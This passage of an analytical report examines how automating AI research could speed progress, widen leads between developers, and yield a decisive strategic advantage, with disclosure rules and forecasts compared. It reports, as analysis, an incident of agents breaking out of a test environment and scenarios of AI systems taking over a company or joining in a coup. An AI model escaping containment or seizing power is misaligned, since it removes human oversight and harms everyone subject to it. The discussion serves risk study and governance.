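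Anthropic's own staff had already been using the model. The company held a 24-hour safety review before it let staff use an early version widely, because it worried that the model might damage its internal systems. This was its first such review for any model. Staff then came to use the model for many kinds of work, often with more permissions and less human involvement than before. By August, Claude models led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. The restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks had also kept a strong research assistant from most of Anthropic's competitors.

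OpenAI instead divided access to GPT-6 Astra by function. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety tests, then released it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. It promised access within days to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, but kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers.

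Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. The comparison is reasonable for cybersecurity, since both companies wanted to give organisations time to fix weaknesses in their systems. But it is misleading for AI research, because most competitors could not buy Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to sell Astra's help with programming and experiments to nearly everyone.

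OpenAI had already taken a broader approach in April. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI planned to offer a specialised cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, and had set aside $10 million in grants for approved security organisations to use its models. This resembles Drexler's idea of separate services, although OpenAI decided who could buy them.

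Risk can also delay the use of a system that a company keeps internal. OpenAI isolated Astra and similar models more strictly during internal development and use, and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Such measures make it harder to use a new model in research immediately.

### How long systems stay inside

Developers rarely publish the date when their staff start using a model. The table gives three cases where some dates are known.

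| System | Internal availability | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech model | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | More than a year |
| GPT-4 | Six months before release | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |

Stix and colleagues collected the OpenAI cases. Anthropic gives the date when internal use of Mythos Preview began, and the summary page *Claude Mythos Preview* dates the system card to 7 April. People outside the partner programme waited more than 42 days.

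The gap seems to have shrunk, but three cases with different starting points can't establish a trend. GPT-4's gap would be about seven months if measured from the end of its main training run, while Mythos Preview's gap is measured from when an early version became widely available to staff. Developers also had different reasons for waiting. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used the time before it released Voice Engine to study the model's safety.

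Like a training pause, a release delay matters more when research is faster. If research moved ten times as fast, developers would make as much progress in 42 days as they make in about 14 months at today's pace, so customers could fall further behind even if developers released models as promptly as before.

Outsiders can also misjudge how advanced AI is if they look only at released models. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November, so for six months the public had little reason to think such a system existed.

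### When shared improvements sustain one another

Selling research systems can change whether AI progress sustains itself, as well as who benefits from it. Two laboratories in Burtsev's model can keep an acceleration going together even if neither could alone. The exact condition depends on a table that gives the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, both at the same developer and at others, after allowing for progress becoming harder. This example has invented numbers:

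| Further improvements at | From one improvement at the leader | From one improvement at the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The rival | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Improvements build up across the group if the table's spectral radius is above 1. For a table like this one, the spectral radius equals the dominant eigenvalue used earlier for software and chips, so the same shortcut works. The developers' effects on each other multiply to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. On their own, the developers fall short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.05. Since 0.08 is larger than 0.05, the group is self-amplifying, with a spectral radius of about 1.05.

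If the leader gets only half as much benefit from the rival's work, 0.1 instead of 0.2, the product of the two firms' effects on each other falls to 0.04 and the spectral radius falls to 0.98. If the leader gets nothing back, the spectral radius is 0.9, however much the rival gains from the leader's systems. So if no developer could sustain the process alone, selling research systems makes the group self-amplifying only if the seller also benefits from the buyers' work.

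Benefits can return to the leader in several ways. A rival may publish a discovery or improve software that everyone uses, and its employees may later work for the leader. Burtsev also mentions shared infrastructure and developers observing one another. Some of this would continue even if nobody sold a research system, so keeping systems private reduces how much companies benefit from one another's work but doesn't eliminate it.

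Unlike Burtsev's basic model, Cunningham and colleagues' calculation includes revenue in the feedback. In their calculation, a sale could therefore help sustain an acceleration even if the buyer contributed no ideas.

Burtsev simulates three ways of organising AI research. He measures research effort relative to a reference level, before any help from AI, and counts time from 2026.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Time for an improvement to help research | Time until roughly human-level AI | Further time until AI far beyond it |
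|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 years | 6.1 years |
| Open group of developers | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Competing international blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 years | 4.4 years |

The open group puts in 20 per cent less effort than the closed laboratories, and its improvements take longer to feed back into research. It still gets from human-level AI to far beyond it in less than half the time, because each developer benefits strongly from the others' improvements, although none could sustain the process alone. The leading closed laboratory starts exactly at the threshold for doing so, but it benefits little from its competitors' improvements.

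These results depend on Burtsev's illustrative assumptions about how much developers learn from one another. The most doubtful is that sharing reduces effort by only 20 per cent, since companies might invest much less in research if they expected competitors to copy every discovery. Burtsev proves the group condition only for a version of the model without delays. In his model of a single developer, delays affect how quickly an acceleration builds up but not whether it does, and the same may well be true of a group.

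In this model, keeping research systems secret protects the leading firm's advantage but can slow even that firm's progress. Sharing the systems widely could reduce inequality between companies and also speed up takeoff.

### Acceleration that outsiders cannot see

Stix and colleagues give a simple example of how research might speed up inside a company. In it, algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, but a new AI researcher raises the yearly gain to ninefold, so the company makes a year's normal progress in six months.

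They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it is a twofold speed-up by the definition used here, because the company gets two threefold gains in a year instead of one. A threefold speed-up would make algorithms 27 times as efficient each year and compress a year's progress into four months. The difference matters when comparing forecasts, because a "tripled" rate can mean either a twofold or a threefold speed-up.

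If the company released nothing for those six months, someone extending the old trend would estimate that its algorithms had become about 1.7 times as efficient, when they had become 3 times as efficient. The error would grow even faster if each new system also sped up the next stage of research.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, similarly predicts that automation will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors" and probably not as one recognisable event. It adds that many people might not notice an acceleration even in released models, because AI already improves faster than they can follow. This is a reason to watch measures of research as well as new products.

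Outsiders could learn of a long acceleration inside a firm from its chip orders or its employees. Some already have direct access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. But companies are free to withdraw this access, so governments can't rely on it.

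### What developers must report

Kwon and Casper compared the main rules for advanced AI as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use, while the European Union's rules cover it less directly. The fourth entry in the table is only a proposal.

| Rules | What developers must report about internal use | What regulators may still not know |
|---|---|---|
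| California's SB 53 | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risks every three months, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | The test results behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and registration every two years | Which systems a registered company uses internally |
| European Union's AI Act and code of practice | General safety procedures and serious incidents | Detailed test results for unreleased models |
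| Proposed US AI Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and models on request | That an unreleased system exists |

The American state laws also require large developers to publish how they assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the term. A developer could start with a few users and gradually give a model more work, so it may be unclear when the review is due.

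It is also unclear how much European law requires companies to report about unreleased models. Kwon and Casper think the law covers most general-purpose models that companies use internally, because using a model as part of a working system can count as placing it on the market. Yet they also expect regulators to receive only general safety procedures for unreleased systems, since the detailed reports apply to models placed on the market. These readings are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, a detailed report would seem to be required.

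The American federal proposal has an even larger gap. It would let officials demand a company's code and models, but they would need to know which company to ask. It would also ban companies that had not cooperated from releasing a model, but this would not deter a company that never planned to release it.

Companies could comply fully with these rules and still reveal little about the speed of AI progress. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A summary of catastrophic risks need not include how much of the research AI does, how much faster research has become or how many AI systems the company runs as researchers. Quarterly reports could also arrive too late if research sped up a great deal.

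*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that governments collect some indicators confidentially, including how companies divide their computing power, and possibly combine the figures for the whole industry. Combining them would protect trade secrets, but officials would need each company's figures to see whether one was pulling ahead. In a hypothetical industry of four companies, if research became four times as fast at one and stayed the same at the other three, the average speedup would be only 1.75 times.

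Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider outside tests of new systems before companies use them internally, or inspectors who work inside the companies. Inspectors with enough technical knowledge could notice a change between quarterly reports. A government could also use the rules to favour one company by slowing only its competitors.

### How closely practice matches Drexler's account

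Drexler expected research capacity to be spread across many services. AI developers can already get several research inputs from outside their own firms, though usually not the best versions.

| Research input | What is available outside | What leading developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Paid access to released models | The newest models and versions with fewer restrictions |
| Open-weight models | Models that anyone can download and run | Their strongest models, in most cases |
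| Training data | Data and expert demonstrations from specialist firms | Records of their own research and customers |
| Training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise | Environments from outside suppliers | Environments built around their own work |
| Evaluation | Public tests and independent evaluators | Many results for unreleased models |
| Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use | Tools and services for adapting some models | Their full training methods |

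Open-weight models matter especially to Drexler's account because their developers cannot easily stop people from using them. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A university or small company can therefore use fairly recent AI in its research even if every leading laboratory refuses to sell to it.

Suppliers can also spread improvements among companies that share nothing directly. If a firm designs a better training environment and sells it to three laboratories, all three can improve their models. An exclusive contract would limit the benefit to one laboratory, so improvements may not spread even when there are many suppliers.

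In 2026, Drexler's account describes the industry as a whole better than it describes any one laboratory. Several developers have strong research systems, and improvements pass between them through products, open models, suppliers and employees. But within each leading developer, the newest model works directly with private code, past experiments and a large supply of chips, a combination that customers can't buy even though they can buy much of the model's ability.

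## When a lead becomes a decisive advantage

A developer that keeps its best research system to itself may pull ahead of its competitors without gaining any power over them. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one "sufficient to enable" its holder, which can be a company, a country or an AI system, "to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability to dominate, so the holder might never use the advantage, or might try and fail.

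Getting from a lead in AI to a decisive advantage takes four steps:

1. One developer or country gets ahead in AI.
2. Its lead lasts or grows while everyone's research speeds up.
3. It turns better AI into economic, military or political power.
4. Its rivals fail to stop it by catching up, joining forces or attacking.

If each of the four steps had a 75 per cent chance of following from the ones before (an invented figure), the chance of all four would be about 32 per cent.

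### The same lag at a faster pace

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year for both a leader and a rival, and the rival is always four months behind. The leader's algorithms are then 3^(1/3), or about 1.4, times as efficient as the rival's. If research becomes ten times as fast for both, each makes as much progress in four months as it previously made in 40. The leader's algorithms are then 3^(10/3), or about 39, times as efficient as the rival's, even though the rival is still only four months behind and neither developer has made a sudden jump.

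The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows today. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is about 2.5-fold a year. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is about 6.3-fold a year. With a constant lag of four months, the gap would be:

| Pace of research for both | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year today | 3-fold | 6.3-fold |
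|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Twice today's | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 times | 4.8 | 6.2 | 22 |
| 10 times | 23 | 39 | 474 |

With a 39-fold gap, the leader could run 39 times as many AI researchers as the rival on the same chips, or train a much better model. If better algorithms raise the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as much as extra computing does, the gap is worth about 24 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

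A decisive advantage also has to hold against everyone else combined. Suppose the leader faces ten rivals, each with as many chips as the leader but four months behind, and their research capacities simply add up. The leader has about a seventh of their combined capacity at today's pace of AI progress, but almost four times their combined capacity at ten times that pace.

### If rivals buy, copy or steal the improvements

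These gaps assume that the lag stays at four months however fast research becomes. If improvements also spread faster, the gap is much smaller (efficiency again triples each year at today's pace):

| Rival's lag | Gap at today's pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 39 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 month | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 12 days | 1.04 | 1.4 |

To keep the gap at its present size, rivals would have to cut their lag from four months to 12 days. They can buy access to the leader's models, but only when the leader chooses to release them. Copying the leader's methods takes research, but AI can speed that up, and a rival who knows that a method works can skip many failed attempts. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would immediately cut the lag to the age of the stolen copy. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model and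 the skill to build on it.

Hanson expected improvements to spread widely through trade between firms. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that leaks, spying and the ordinary spread of technology happen at a human pace. Faster research doesn't make engineers change jobs ten times as often. The commenter also expects a country that is further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack. The objection seems right for secrets that people carry, but less so for products, because an open-weight model can reach the whole world in a day.

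RAND, an American research organisation, describes a similar disagreement about countries. On one view, rivals can invest and imitate until they catch up, so the main uncertainty is how long that takes. On the other, advanced AI could let a leader entrench itself permanently and limit its rivals' ability to compete. To do that, the leader would need both a large lead and a way to stop rivals from closing it.

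### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could gain the ability to dominate even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that such a future would give one project this ability at 30 per cent or more.

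He argued that at several times in the past 300 years, a thirty-year lead in technology would have been enough for one country to take over the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could keep defeating planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. A few advanced countries divided up most of the world, and it was mainly resistance from the others that stopped any one of them from taking all of it. He also thought that if the whole of Germany in 1939 went back in time to fight the world of 1910, it would very probably win.

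He reasoned that if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect as a thirty-year lead would have had then. In his illustrative scenario, the leader is six months ahead at the crucial time, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, and it would match a thirty-year lead only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

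The historical cases are also stronger evidence that a technological lead wins battles than that it lets a country rule the world. A country with a steamship can sink another country's wooden fleet, but the steamship doesn't enable it to govern that country. Germany in 1939 depended on fuel, parts and imports that the world of 1910 could not have supplied.

Kokotajlo argued convincingly that a project could gain a decisive advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it can use everyone's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. He expected secrets to last long enough, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from an AI project. He also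 thought investors could support a project that sold little, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind through large losses.

The example of the bomb also counts against him, because it gave the United States a large technological lead that did not end in dominance. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it lacked either the ability or the will to take over the world.

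### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. In an invented example, a leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 new ideas a year, so the leader is almost four months ahead. If the rival starts to gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader only 11 days ahead.

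He compares two developers to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, and a four-month lag then leads to a 39-fold gap. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

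Keeping a three-year lead throughout a smooth takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was more likely than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as AI research. He also guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead to gain a decisive advantage.

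A commenter asked whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas after all, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. It probably depends on what the ideas are. Thirty secrets alongside 10,000 public discoveries would give little general advantage, but one of them could be a way to break into every rival's computers.

Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of companies. Kokotajlo answered that a company could gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirty tricks, so it would not have to fight it.

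### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler focuses on the world a powerful new system would enter. Bostrom listed six "superpowers", including hacking, strategic planning and economic production. An agent has one of them only if it is far better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", which only have to be enormous by present standards. A system that could take over today's world might be unremarkable in one that already had many equally strong AI services.

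Drexler proposes using those services to prepare. AI systems would first play attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers, to learn what the defenders need. Governments would then deploy defences with a large margin of safety, watch for dangerous physical capabilities, and use enough force to stop an attack. The defences would work whether or not a hostile agent shared human values. He calls this an abstract sketch and leaves open how rival governments would agree on impartial security services.

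It matters a great deal whether defenders prepare before strong AI agents arrive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, so even firms at the centre of AI had not prepared well enough for agents of that strength. Preparation may be easier in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace more easily in computer security, where both are largely digital. In biology, faster research could help the attacker more, because a virus spreads by itself but people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

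Drexler's argument is most convincing when a single agent appears in a world where others already have capable AI services. It is weaker if one company owns most of those services, because they would then add to that company's power instead of limiting it. Drexler concedes that automated AI research could quickly open a large gap between first and second place, and that this could give the leader a decisive advantage.

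### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leading country in AI could dominate through economic growth alone, without breaking international norms. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts earlier gets further ahead, much as with algorithmic efficiency.

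Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, and all other countries follow the same growth path a year later. The leader would produce more than all the others combined once its output grew about threefold within a year. To produce 99 per cent of world output, it would have to grow about 300-fold within a year. If the lag were four months, the same growth would have to happen in four months.

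Forethought concludes that the leader could pass 99 per cent, but only if it tried hard to. One reason is that companies in the leading country would want to sell AI abroad, and their customers could use it to copy the country's other technology. To prevent this, the government would have to restrain its exporters, which would cost them revenue and alert other countries to its intentions.

Forethought's analysis sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. The commenter who expected leaks to stay slow thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. A country that needs imported chips and raw materials would struggle to meet that condition. Rivals would also have time to react, because the economic route requires factories and power stations that take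 years to build.

Political power could change faster. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can plan and act far better than the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research, for example in cyberattacks, into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that automated important functions would depend on fewer people, so people could no longer stop a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate.

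These routes need much less than 99 per cent of world output, which makes them more plausible for a company or a small group. The argument about checks is qualitative, and Chan and colleagues don't estimate how large a lead would be enough. They also say that the spread of AI to others, or progress in fields where defence is easier than attack, could preserve the balance.

### How large the leads are now

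In the clearest measurement, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones on average. That is about 5 points on the ECI, which rises by about 15 points a year. The leader's closest competitor is probably less far behind, since it usually has a closed model of its own. By Kokotajlo's standard, a four-month lead would match a thirty-year lead in the Industrial Revolution only if progress were 90 times as fast as it was then.

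Those four months are the gap between released models, but Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before outside partners did. If developers of open models released theirs immediately, the real lag would be almost five and a half months. The extra 42 days would hardly matter at today's pace of progress, but at ten times that pace they would widen the lead from 39-fold to nearly 140-fold.

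The time a developer spends at the top of the ECI can be a misleading measure of its lead because it also depends on release timing. Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every four months, with their releases staggered by two months. They take turns at the top for two months each. If one skips a release, the other stays at the top for six months without getting further ahead in research. A long stay is better evidence of a growing lead if the margin in points also grows.

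A lead can also grow when one developer speeds up more than the others. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If a leader kept up that pace while its rivals continued at the old pace, it would gain almost 11 months of progress on them every year. But METR's estimate is fragile, so the true gain could be much smaller.

The lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have produced many of the strongest open models. If the best open model is Chinese, China's best released model is at most about four months behind the leading American one. The gap in private models could be larger if the United States gains more from internal research, or smaller if Chinese companies also hold back their best systems.

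Spending on computing is much less equal. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on computing for research and development in 2024 as the Chinese developer Z.ai did over a one-year period that extended past the end of 2024, and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are among the smaller Chinese developers, so these figures overstate the gap between the United States and China. Still, if companies with such different budgets can stay within months of one another, spending more is not enough to secure a long lead while discoveries spread.

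Computing power could matter more once AI does the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI needed as much computing power per token as today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would have 2 million. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, the leader would do only about 2.5 to 5 times as much research (with λ between 0.4 and 0.7), but it could also run ten times as many experiments.

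### Alliances

Rivals that can't match the leader individually may be able to do so by working together. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of the computing, four rivals have 15 per cent each, and λ is 0.7 (the computing shares are invented). The leader does about twice as much research as any one rival. If the four rivals work as one laboratory, they do about a third more research than the leader.

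Kokotajlo doubted that such alliances would form easily. He thought AI progress depended on a few talented people talking face to face, and that this is harder to share than goods. That argument has become weaker as AI systems do more of the research, since partners can copy a model and its records in full. They would still have to trust one another with their best secrets. He added that a successful alliance might itself gain a decisive advantage, and that only a few people would control it, however broad it was.

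An alliance between a company and its government can strengthen the leader instead. The company provides the models, and the government can provide electricity, military force and protection from spies. Together they are much closer to Christiano's major power than to a company acting alone. The alliance also gives officials a chance to limit what the company does, at least while they understand its systems well enough.

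Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rival states to threaten or take pre-emptive action. A war could therefore start long before the lead was large enough to win it. But rivals can't respond to an acceleration inside a laboratory until they notice it, which might take months.

### One dominant company or one dominant agent

A dominant company could run thousands of separate AI services, none of which could take over anything alone. The company would still depend on employees, owners, chip suppliers and a government, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. An AI agent that had gained control of its own computers and could defend them would depend on far fewer people. Laws on ownership and competition might restrain the company but would do little to restrain the agent.

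When Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over a government, he usually assumes that AI systems the company built or bought have already taken over the company. From outside, the company's rise might look like ordinary commercial success.

Having many companies does not rule out a takeover by AI either. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes powerful AI systems joining together in a coup against the existing order. Competition between companies might not prevent this if they all relied on similar models with similar faults. Drexler expects diverse systems with competing tasks to make such collusion fragile. His case for a safe, widely shared takeoff therefore depends on real differences between the systems, which having many companies does not guarantee.

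## Comparing the estimate with published forecasts

How far a leader pulls ahead depends on the pace of research. Several groups have published forecasts of that pace, or of the date when AI will do the research. These forecasts are a useful check on an estimate only if both concern the same quantity under the same conditions. If the numbers still disagree, the next task is to find which step of the assessment the forecasters disagree on.

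The most common mistake is to treat a forecast of when AI will automate research as a forecast of how fast progress will then be. Someone who expects automation by 2029 may think that progress will then be twice as fast, or a hundred times as fast.

Forecasts can also measure different quantities that sound alike. Suppose a reader expects AI to make algorithms improve four times as fast, and compares this with a forecast about effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each factor supplies half of the growth (an invented share) and the amount of computation keeps growing at its old pace, effective compute will grow only 2.5 times as fast. Algorithms would have to improve five times as fast for effective compute to grow three times as fast.

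### A threefold acceleration by 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 people with experience of forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years (a hypothetical figure), it would have to grow a millionfold in two years. The median estimate was 20 per cent among those with AI forecasting experience and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

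The question is still open, but the last two-year period that counts begins around the start of 2027. Progress has sped up since the baseline years, with Epoch AI's index rising about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, another speed-up of about 1.6 times would be enough. That makes 20 per cent look less extreme, although Epoch AI's comparison covers different years. A speed-up from any cause would count, including one from larger training runs.

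METR also asked what would change the participants' minds. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, while the experts' would move only slightly, to 20.5 per cent. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be weak evidence to both groups, because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

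The two groups therefore differ partly over how much research AI will be able to do, and partly over whether that would speed up progress. Oddly, assuming that AI could manage month-long projects hardly changed the experts' median. They may have expected this anyway, and the median of eight answers can also stay the same when some of them change. METR calls the results only suggestive. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences, such as unprecedented changes in world energy use, and assuming a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.

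### A forecast built on coding speed-up

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

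In August the AI Futures Project changed its preferred method from one based on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have. It now gives most weight to coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. The simplest version uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates: AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

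The table applies the same calculation to other starting points.

| Coding speed-up today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4 times | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The top row is close to the larger gain in METR's late-2025 trial, and the bottom row uses the estimate by Anthropic's staff. The growth rate is harder to defend than either of these figures. It comes mainly from two Anthropic surveys, seven months apart, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so they are not directly comparable. Taken literally, they imply a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude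 Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

Extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. With the inputs of Brendan Halstead, another member, the model gave a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent.

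These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a year's delay caused by new laws would not be evidence against them. An automated coder would not make research 20 times as fast, since automating all the programming in the 40-week project made it only about 1.5 times as fast.

### Other forecasts of arrival

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Thomas Kwa's model, which has 8 adjustable inputs, while the AI Futures model had 33 at the time. Kwa criticised the larger model because changing one assumption about the growth of time horizons could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model uses Amdahl's law and assumes that AI never automates research completely. He estimates that AI could do 25 to 50 per cent of research tasks in January 2026, and his median date for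 it to do more than 99 per cent is 2032. His January estimate is debatable, since Anthropic rated Claude as leading less than 1 per cent of its research in February.

Kwa says his model covers when automation arrives, not how fast takeoff would be. In most of his simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, and AI software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Kwa starts with efficiency growing fivefold a year, and nine years at that pace would multiply it about 2 million times. In many simulations, efficiency therefore grows no faster on average than it does now, even though AI does nearly all the research, because the extra research mostly makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa leaves out superhuman research taste, which could make takeoff faster.

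Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects an earlier date. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he gives at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. The Decoder reported that he gave about 30 per cent for 2027. He bases his forecast on a wide range of tests. On one, in which AI tries to reproduce published research from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On another, in which AI trains small models further, the best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for human researchers.

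Clark argues that most AI research consists of scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could automate the work without radical new ideas. He doubts that AI can produce such ideas yet, and accepts that progress would be slower without them, so his forecast is compatible with a fairly modest speed-up.

Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend METR's time horizons, which Chan and colleagues say have doubled about every three months since 2024. Even if the horizon doubled only every four months, it would grow from the 12 hours that Clark gives for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to about nine months of work by mid-2028.

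The starting point is lower for real research, where OpenAI's agents had a 50 per cent horizon of only a few hours in October 2026. From three hours, the horizon would reach almost two months of work by mid-2028 if it doubled every three months, and about two and a half weeks if it doubled every four. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether test results carry over to real projects. A 50 per cent success rate may also be too low for a developer to stop supervising the agents. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028 as unlikely, and full automation of AI research by then as less likely still. That judgement predates the rapid progress of 2026.

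The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The definition requires AI to outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over AI research long before it meets that definition, so comparing 2050 with Clark's 2028 exaggerates the disagreement.

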